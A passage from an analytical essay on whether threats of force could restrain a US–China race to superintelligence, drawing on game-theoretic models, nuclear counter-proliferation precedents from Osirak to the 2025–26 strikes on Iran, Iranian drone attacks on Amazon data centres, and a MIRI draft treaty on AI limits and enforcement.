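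The result depends mainly on the assumption that the rival will deploy AGI anyway, at the same risk. If *r* is the chance that the rival deploys when the first state waits, the threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*. With *π* at 0.5, it is 2 if the rival is certain to deploy, 12 if *r* is 0.9, 52 if *r* is 0.5 and 102 if the rival would also wait. Tan also assumes that the winner gets nearly all the benefits, but this assumption matters less in his formula. If the follower received a quarter of the benefits, the threshold would rise only from 2 to 4.

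Tan's comparison shows more about what each state expects its rival to do than about how nuclear weapons differ from AI. He contrasts his model, which describes a race already under way, with one by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND, in which states have not yet begun to race. In the RAND model, mutual restraint can be stable if the danger is greater than the advantage of being first.

Distrust makes the race worse. If a government thinks it has a 50% chance of controlling AGI and its rival has a 40% chance, it does better by deploying first, even when AGI is worth nothing. With *D* at 100, its expected loss is 51 if it deploys and 60 if it follows.

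A threat of force could restore some of the missing caution. If the threat convinced a state that its rival would also be stopped, *r* would fall. An attack would also harm only the state that tried to deploy first, so the harm would not cancel out. Tan makes this argument about financial penalties, but it also applies to attacks. An even chance of an attack with a harm of 20 would raise the threshold from 2 to 22. The attack would have to come before deployment, though, because Tan assumes that a state can no longer strike back once its rival has AGI.

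### When both sides have nuclear weapons

The United States and China would still have their nuclear weapons while they threatened each other's AI projects. Strategists have long disagreed about whether such weapons make smaller attacks safer. In 1965, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that if both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to use force on a smaller scale. Others later called this the stability–instability paradox. On this view, one country could sabotage the other's data centre because its rival would hardly risk its own cities in response. The opposing view, which draws heavily on Thomas Schelling's work, is that nobody can be sure a small conflict will stay small, so sensible leaders avoid starting one.

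Conflicts between India and Pakistan provide some evidence for Snyder's argument. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, and hundreds of soldiers died before the Pakistanis withdrew. In May 2025, the two countries struck each other's air bases with missiles and drones, then agreed to a ceasefire after four days of fighting. So states are sometimes willing to attack a nuclear power's territory with conventional weapons. But India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control in 1999, which suggests that fear of escalation limited the fighting.

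Statistical studies disagree about whether nuclear weapons prevent war. Robert Rauchhaus (2009) found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were much less likely to fight wars but more prone to smaller clashes. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015) revisited the question with different methods and found no significant effect on either. There have been few such pairs, so the disagreement may be hard to resolve.

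The Indian and Pakistani strikes were limited both in the weapons used and in what was at stake. An attack on a superintelligence project might be limited only in its weapons, because B's leaders may see losing the project as a threat to their survival, even if nobody dies. As in Fearon's auction, A runs the least risk when it cares much more about superintelligence than B does.

Snyder's argument also requires both nuclear arsenals to remain secure, and superintelligence might make them vulnerable. Fearon doubts this, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that states can adapt their nuclear forces only slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly accelerated weapons research, a rival might find ways to defeat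 these forces faster than their owner could improve them. A state that expected this would have a reason to attack B's project early, while its own nuclear weapons could still discourage B from retaliating.

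## What do past attacks and threats show?

No state is publicly known to have attacked an AI project to keep it from reaching superintelligence. The closest precedents are attempts to stop rivals from building nuclear weapons. Governments in those cases also had to decide, usually on incomplete evidence, whether to attack before the rival succeeded.

| Case | Threat beforehand | Decision | Effect on the programme | Retaliation |
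|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | None official | No attack | Soviet nuclear test, 1949 | – |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | None in public | No attack | Chinese nuclear test, 1964 | – |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Sanctions, backed by visible military preparations | Strike plan, then an agreement | Plutonium production frozen until 2002; nuclear test, 2006 | North Korea threatened war |
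| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | No ultimatum | Air strike | Reactor destroyed; effect on the programme disputed | Little at the time |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | None | Air strike | Reactor destroyed and never rebuilt | None |
| Stuxnet against Iran, about 2007–10 | General threats of force | Secret cyberattack | About 1,000 centrifuges lost, soon replaced | Probably cyberattacks |
| Israel and United States against Iran, June 2025 | Demand with a deadline | Air strikes | Estimated time to a bomb up by about six months | Missiles at Israel and an American base |
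| The same, from February 2026 | Renewed American threats | War | Estimate unchanged in May 2026 | Missiles and drones across the Gulf |

### When governments held back

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. President Truman never adopted the idea. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and knew little about where the Soviet nuclear sites were, and the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe in response. The United States also seemed to have plenty of time. In July 1949, the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

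*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. President Kennedy's officials studied air strikes and sabotage, and in July 1963 he had an envoy ask Nikita Khrushchev about joint action, which Khrushchev would not discuss. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify an attack, and that an attack might miss hidden facilities. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

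China tested its first bomb a month later. American intelligence had predicted in August that China would not test one before the end of the year. It had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium.

In *Nuclear Beliefs* (2017), Rachel Whitlark explains the difference between the two presidents mainly by their beliefs. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be a disaster, while Johnson was less alarmed, although both faced much the same programme. This supports the earlier argument that the credibility of a threat over AI depends on what particular leaders think the technology will do.

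In 1994, North Korea began unloading reactor fuel at Yongbyon, from which it could extract plutonium for several bombs. The Pentagon drew up a plan to destroy the site and was fairly confident that it would work. But American commanders expected a war to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, according to Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas* (1997). North Korea had not tested a nuclear weapon, but its artillery could reach Seoul. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and in October North Korea and the United States agreed to freeze the North's nuclear programme. American reinforcements may have helped persuade North Korea to accept, but so may the promise of fuel and new reactors.

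In all three cases, the rival eventually got the bomb and no nuclear war followed. That record might make leaders hesitate to attack a superintelligence project. But it would reassure only leaders who expected a rival's superintelligence to be about as survivable as a rival's bomb.

### Did bombing Osirak slow Iraq down?

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel had not offered to spare the reactor if Iraq met some condition, so the attack was brute force in Schelling's sense. Iraq was fighting Iran and did little in response. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, and the United States delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel.

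Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor made Iraq's nuclear programme more dangerous. Before the attack, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no dedicated weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. After the attack, Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear physicist from detention and put him to work on a secret programme to enrich uranium. By the time of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

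Khidhir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who defected from Iraq, said in 2003 that the country's nuclear programme had grown from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists have questioned his reliability, so his figures suggest rapid growth but may not be accurate.

People who defend the attack can point to Saddam's own words. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), by Hal Brands and David Palkki, uses captured Iraqi records to show that he already wanted nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, partly so that he could fight Israel without fearing its bombs. He might therefore have started a weapons programme even if the attack had never happened. Defenders can also point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the attack.

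The two accounts are compatible. Saddam may have wanted a bomb all along, and the attack may have given him a reason to want it sooner. The delay proved valuable largely because Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, after which inspectors dismantled the programme. Nobody in Israel could have planned on that in 1981. The attack also led Iraq to replace a reactor that foreigners could visit with a secret programme that Western intelligence services mostly missed.

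### Keeping an attack secret

In 2007, Israel showed the United States evidence that Syria was building a reactor in its eastern desert, and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined. His intelligence agencies were confident it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel destroyed the reactor alone that September and did not admit doing so until 2018. Israeli leaders hoped their silence would let President Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating. Assad did not retaliate, and he denied that there had been a reactor.

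Syria never rebuilt its reactor. This is probably the clearest success in the table, but the programme was unusually fragile. According to the CIA, Syria depended on North Korean help, and it had a single reactor. After an attack, an American or Chinese AI project could move to other data centres at home.

Most analysts attribute the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months, and Ivanka Barzashka argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that its enrichment capacity grew during the period of the attack. For some time, Iranian engineers reportedly blamed faulty parts. American officials later linked Iran to cyberattacks on American banks and to malware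 that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

Stuxnet fits the earlier argument that states are more likely to carry out cyberattacks than other kinds of sabotage, and that a determined rival can often withstand them. But its effect on centrifuges is only a rough guide to what a cyberattack could do to an AI model, because the model's owners might stop trusting it after an attack.

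### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

In spring 2025, President Trump gave Iran about two months to accept a new nuclear agreement, and threatened to bomb the country if it refused. Israel attacked on 13 June, just after the deadline, when another round of talks was days away. The United States joined on 22 June and bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, and a few at an American base in Qatar after giving notice. The threat was sincere, but it failed to coerce Iran into an agreement.

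Before the attack, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Twelve days of bombing by two of the world's most capable air forces had added about six months to that estimate, which is roughly Delaney's threshold for a successful attack on an AI project.

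The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Ynet reported in May that the estimate was still nine months to a year. One reason was that American forces had mostly attacked conventional military targets. Some analysts also thought that few important nuclear targets were left that could be destroyed easily and safely. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, said that Iran's nuclear material was probably too deep underground for American bombs. But the setback may be larger than the estimate suggests, because Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector, argues that the killings destroyed practical know-how, even though bombing can't destroy knowledge.

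Iran's most valuable nuclear material seems to have survived the strikes, and model weights would be even harder to destroy. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, just below weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by Albright's institute that 265 to 287 kilograms may lie buried at Isfahan. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which Iran could move without large vehicles if it could reach them.

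The attacks also left other governments knowing less about Iran's nuclear program. International inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 they still could not say where the uranium was. It also reports Iran's argument that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatened to attack it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. They have never seen the plant and don't know exactly where it is.

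In 2020, after an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, Iran also started digging a tunnel complex nearby known as Pickaxe Mountain. The June 2025 strikes did not hit it. In July 2026, Trump said the United States would hit the area "very probably pretty soon" (Yeung, *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility*, 2026). He repeated the threat in September and on 10 November. On 26 November, he said that Pickaxe Mountain would be the target if strikes resumed, but that the United States had seen no real activity there (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Iran : Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise*, 2026). Analysts of satellite images see more traffic around the site than ever before, but can't tell whether it contains centrifuges.

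Iran can hardly doubt that the United States is willing to bomb it. Even so, American intelligence analysts concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). This may be partly because Iran, having been bombed between rounds of talks, lacks assurance that negotiating will protect it. *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (Rai, 2026) reports that Qatar and Pakistan were still passing proposals between the two sides in late November.

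### How often threats work

These cases are famous partly because they were dramatic, so they may not be typical. Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) lists 210 episodes in which one state demanded something of another and threatened force. The target complied fully in about 41% of them.

This rate looks low given that the threatening state was often much stronger. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that a state's strength can make its threats less effective. The weaker state expects a powerful opponent to make more demands later, so it resists early to show that it will not give in easily. This is Schelling's problem of the second mile. The United States would face this problem if it demanded that China stop an AI project after years of export controls.

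In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same 210 threats to test whether nuclear weapons make compellent threats more effective. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met all the demands without serious fighting. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time and other states about 32%. After accounting for other differences between the cases, they found no sign that nuclear weapons help. They argue this is because nuclear weapons are useful for punishing an attacker, but using them to win a dispute over territory or policy would do a state more harm than good.

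Nuclear weapons may still help states coerce, because some rivals may give way before anyone makes a threat, and data on threats leave those cases out. Suppose a nuclear-armed state has 100 disputes. In 40 of them the rival gives way without being threatened. The state threatens the other 60 rivals and succeeds against 12. It gets its way in 52 disputes, but its threats have a success rate of only 20%. A state without nuclear weapons that had to threaten all 100 rivals, and succeeded against 32, would look more effective in the data, with a success rate of 32%.

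Matthew Kroenig reaches a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He examined 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to achieve its goals. If he is right, the United States has some advantage over China. But 20 crises is a small sample, and observations from the same crisis are not independent.

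Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks themselves in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They examined when, between 1941 and 2000, one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another state that had no nuclear weapons. Either was more likely if the two states had fought before, their foreign policies differed widely, or the state with the programme was highly autocratic.

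From Washington's perspective, all three are true of China, while from Beijing's, two are true of the United States. On this evidence, each government would probably at least consider attacking the other's project. But Fuhrmann and Kreps count considering an attack together with carrying one out, so they treat America's discussions about China in 1964 the same way as Israel's bombing of Osirak. Their result is therefore better evidence of which states feel threatened than of which will act. The targets they studied also could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

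### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

States have now attacked data centres too. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, while Help Net Security attributed that damage to debris from a downed drone. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

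Amazon divides its sites in each region into zones so that one zone can take over if another fails. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so customers' usual backup plans failed, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. Banking and payment services went down. Fires and the water used to fight them did further damage. In April, a strike damaged a second site in Bahrain.

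Recovery has been slow. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that more than six months after the attack, over 130 computing services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five in each country. In September, Amazon said it was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE but had run out of ways to recover data left behind in Bahrain. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

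A few cheap drones can put a data centre out of action for most of a year. But Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions, and many did. A state with spare data centres elsewhere could move an AI project in the same way, unless the attacker could reach those data centres too.

#### The threat to Stargate

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening a much larger target, Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate this $30 billion AI data centre, which is under construction near Abu Dhabi. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not public. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Help Net Security reported in June that Iran had not carried out the threat.

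Iran does not appear to have attacked Abu Dhabi's AI campus since threatening to do so. Construction was continuing in October, and in mid-November ACN Newswire's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as due in 2026. Iran may have held back because of the truce it reached with the United States on 7 April, because the base is well defended, or because it never intended to attack. The threat remains. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament told governments and investors in the Gulf not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help attack Iran, and warned of "enforcement" against those who did.

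So far, nobody seems to have complied. EnterpriseAM found no broad stoppages on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects, although some developers' boards have become more cautious. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi complex as of September, but the war may not be the only reason.

The UAE has responded much as the earlier discussion of burial and dispersal would predict. The original plan put five gigawatts of data centres on one campus. Officials now expect to spread most of the data centres around the country, and are considering putting some underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains, Reuters reports. They also plan to add air defences. These measures would have been expensive even before the war, and the fact that they are being considered shows that engineers and officials take burying at least part of a large AI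 complex seriously.

#### Why this is not a test of MAIM

Iran attacked Amazon's data centers to retaliate against countries that host American forces, not to slow the development of AI. According to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain*, an unsigned report, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it ran work for the American military. The damaged sites provided ordinary cloud computing, and no American laboratory had to stop training a model because of the damage. Even under the speaker's warning in October, a company could build superintelligence as long as it did not help Iran's enemies.

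Iran was also already under attack, so it risked making an existing war somewhat worse, whereas a government that bombs data centres in peacetime risks starting one. The attacks are therefore good evidence about how easily drones can damage data centres and how owners respond, but much weaker evidence about whether a government at peace would carry out a threat against a rival's AI project.

### Cases involving nuclear powers

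Nearly all the attacks so far were against weaker states that had no nuclear weapons. The exceptions mostly come from wars already under way. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona in 1991, and Ukraine destroyed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with drones in June 2025. Neither Israel nor Russia answered with nuclear weapons. But Iraq and Ukraine were already fighting for high stakes, and neither had nuclear weapons.

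The closest precedent for a threat between the United States and China is probably the Soviet Union's threat against China in 1969. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought over an island on their border in March, and China refused to resume border talks. The Soviet Union moved more forces to the area and let foreign governments learn that it might bomb China's nuclear facilities. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. China had tested its first nuclear bomb five years earlier but had few ways to deliver one to Moscow.

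Michael Gerson concludes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) that China did not take the danger of a Soviet attack seriously at first but became alarmed in late August 1969. It agreed to talks, and before they began in October its leaders left Beijing for fear of a surprise attack. The Soviet threat seems to have worked without an attack, but the Soviet Union had demanded only negotiations. China continued its nuclear programme and held two more tests that September. A state that told China to give up superintelligence would be demanding far more, and China can now destroy that state's cities.

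## Would an international agreement make force more credible?

The Soviet Union threatened China in 1969 on its own authority. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence could instead propose a rule for both countries and threaten force against whichever breaks it. The rival would have several reasons to take this threat more seriously, even though the weapons would be the same.

An agreement would define a breach in advance. B would have signed the definition, so it could hardly claim to have misunderstood it, and A could not change it alone. Inspectors would give A better evidence than spies can. An engineer at B's laboratory who reported a secret project would be a whistleblower under the agreement rather than a traitor. A would also accept the limits itself, which would make its assurance to B easier to believe.

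Sharing the losses would also make force more credible. If support from other governments halved the expected losses from retaliation in the starting case of the attack condition, the threshold for *p* would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. But each member of a coalition may hope that another member will attack instead.

### How states enforce the nuclear rules

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has about 190 members. Under its bargain, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them but promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons, and in return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

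The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, called safeguards, to verify that these members are not diverting civilian material to weapons. For the material that is easiest to turn into a bomb, it aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within about a month. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken the safeguards rules, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise military action. The NPT itself does not authorise any attack.

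Enforcement through the UN Security Council can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. All its sanctions resolutions against Iran rested on Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers only measures short of armed force. The threats to bomb Iran came from the United States and Israel, acting outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

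In 2015, Iran accepted tighter limits on its nuclear program in a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. The deal capped its stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, which helped lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. In exchange, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions.

Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions on Iran, but the deal also included a way around this. Under its "snapback" clause, any participant could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, so Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning.

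The snapback clause restored sanctions, but too late to matter much. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran began exceeding them the following year. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025. The sanctions returned that September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. By then, three months had passed since Israel and the United States bombed Iran. A state considering a deal over AI might worry most about the American withdrawal, because Iran lost its promised benefits while it was still complying.

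The NPT has done much better with most other countries. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Most members have probably complied because they did not want a bomb or could rely on an ally's, rather than because they feared an attack. A shared rule can therefore reduce the number of countries anyone needs to threaten. Such a rule would help less with superintelligence if both leading countries wanted to build it.

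### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with the first proposal for controlling nuclear weapons. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. Violators would face swift and sure punishment, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it.

The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto, because the United States could usually count on a majority in the Council. It also objected to having to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project first, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Soviet diplomats instead proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones before any serious inspection. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none,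 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan was never adopted.

Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier American draft without the punishment clause, thought the clause added nothing and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union refuse. He had a point, since punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war whatever the Council's voting rules were. But the Soviet Union would probably have refused even without the clause, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb and had little reason to stop while only the Americans had one.

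The AI equivalent would be an American proposal that China stop first while American companies kept their most advanced systems. China would have similar reasons to refuse.

### A draft treaty that authorises force

Unlike the NPT, a recently proposed AI treaty would authorise attacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and MIRI colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

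The draft bans new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Sixteen of those chips would need about two years at their full rated speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cheat would need many hidden clusters to get there much sooner.

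Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. Nobody would have to report a run of that size, and the 16 chips could finish it in three days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls the level at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

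The draft therefore bans research on more efficient training and better AI chips as well. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and be stationed inside some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, so this may be feasible. But negotiators would have to decide which research the ban covers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which takes the MIRI draft as its model, leaves that question open. Until it is settled, the research ban is a much vaguer red line than the limit on training.

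If a member suspects another of a breach, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An inspection team can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. Responses to a breach start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these fail, or there is no time for them, members may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

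A state that takes such action must publicly explain its purpose, identify its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. These rules would give a threatened state better assurance than anything in MAIM, because that state would know in advance how to end an attack.

#### Who would enforce it against the United States or China?

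The draft's weakness is its Executive Council, which starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. China could therefore block any short-notice inspection of a Chinese site and any formal finding that it had broken the agreement, and the United States could do the same for itself. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto, but the draft probably needs it, since neither country would join otherwise.

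However, any member with "credible evidence" may take a Protective Action without the Council's approval, and the Council reviews it afterwards. If the United States struck a Chinese data centre, it could veto a finding that the strike was improper. In a dispute between the two leading countries, each would judge the evidence for itself, so the threat would be almost as unilateral as before. The agreed limits and whatever inspectors had already seen would still make it more credible.

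The threat is far more credible against anyone other than the United States and China, because few countries could defy the two together or obtain enough advanced chips without them. Abecassis compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition, and gives historical examples of former enemies that united against an urgent common danger. The comparison fits a third country's project well, but it fits less well when one of the coalition's two leaders runs the project.

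A member that left the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence. Arms control treaties are normally easier to leave. START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, required only six months' notice, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out. But a great power may skip the formal procedure, as Russia did in 2023 when it suspended its participation in New START, a successor treaty.

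#### Which comes first, the treaty or the threat?

MAIM's supporters say that a treaty will fail unless someone threatens to enforce it. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They note that similar agreements often leave the use of force implicit, but their MIRI draft makes it explicit because they regard deterrence as core to the agreement. The two camps differ mostly about the order of steps. MAIM's supporters would start with threats and hope that these lead to inspections, while the MIRI draft starts with limits and inspections and leaves force until last.

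MAIM's order has the advantage that a state can start without anyone's permission. The MIRI draft needs governments that are already very frightened of superintelligence, and it acknowledges that the political will does not exist. But two governments that frightened would be easier to restrain even without an agreement, so part of the agreement's apparent strength comes from the fear they would need to have before signing it.

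MIRI has continued to promote the idea. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, presents the draft as one possible agreement. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also provides for Protective Actions. In a July version for conference proceedings, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still maintain that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today.

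That claim has become harder to defend. The 2025 text relied partly on a judgement that running the AI systems of August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence. A year later, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development. If existing systems can do the forbidden research, inspectors have to check what those systems are working on as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than checking training alone.

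### When does cheating pay?

A state gains by cheating if the benefit is larger than the chance of detection times the penalty. Suppose secret progress is worth 50 to B and the penalty is 60. If inspectors detect 60% of violations, the expected penalty is 36, so B cheats. If they detect 90%, the expected penalty is 54, so B complies. Inspectors would need to detect more than about 83% of violations to deter B.

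Detection deters cheating only if members act on it. If inspectors catch 90% of violations but members punish only 90% of those caught, the expected penalty drops to 48.6, and B cheats. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives the example of the Treaty of Versailles. The other parties knew that Germany was violating the treaty's limits on its arms, but lacked the political will to enforce them.

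The rule assumes that B keeps its gain even when it is caught, which is reasonable if B has already finished its superintelligence. But if members detect the project early and destroy it, B gets the 50 only when nobody notices. With a 60% chance of detection, cheating is then worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 60 = −16, so B complies. With these payoffs, a 46% chance of detection would be enough. Force that stops a project in time can therefore make up for quite poor inspections in a way that sanctions imposed years later cannot.

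### When does restraint hold?

Two RAND studies use game theory to examine when the United States and China would hold back without anyone forcing them. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can each develop AGI cautiously or quickly. The first to succeed gets *W* and the other gets *S*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is cautious, it wins with a probability *x* of less than one half. If either goes fast, both lose *c* because of the greater danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

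A country that speeds up while its rival stays cautious raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*) × (*W* − *S*). If that exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both go fast even though both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, neither country wants to speed up while the other stays cautious, but they may still race if each expects the other to.

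With invented numbers, let *W* be 100, *S* be 20 and *x* be 0.3, so that speeding up is worth 16 before counting the danger. If *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma:

| Each country's payoff when *c* is 10 | Rival is cautious | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Going cautiously | 60 | 34 |
| Going fast | 66 | 50 |

Each country does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, yet both would get 60 if they were cautious and only 50 if they raced. If *c* is 30, a country that speeds up against a cautious rival gets only 46, less than the 60 it would get by staying cautious, so mutual caution can last.

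An enforced agreement could have the same effect as a larger *c*. Mutual caution would become stable if speeding up brought an expected penalty of more than 6. If the chance of detection were 60%, a penalty just above 10 would be enough. But if B suspected that A was already racing, only an expected penalty above 16 would keep B cautious. This extension is not in the RAND study, but it suggests that enforcement works much better when the two sides already roughly trust each other.

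Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. In the example, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the benefit of caution needs to exceed that of speeding up by only 0.67 per round. The required difference rises to 6 if the chance is 50% and to 24 if it is 80%. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI seemed distant, when governments also see the least need for one.

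Each country could also threaten to race forever if the other cheats once. This threat can support restraint only if each can detect the other's cheating. The model also assumes that both governments assess the dangers and rewards in the same way, which the earlier sections gave plenty of reasons to doubt.

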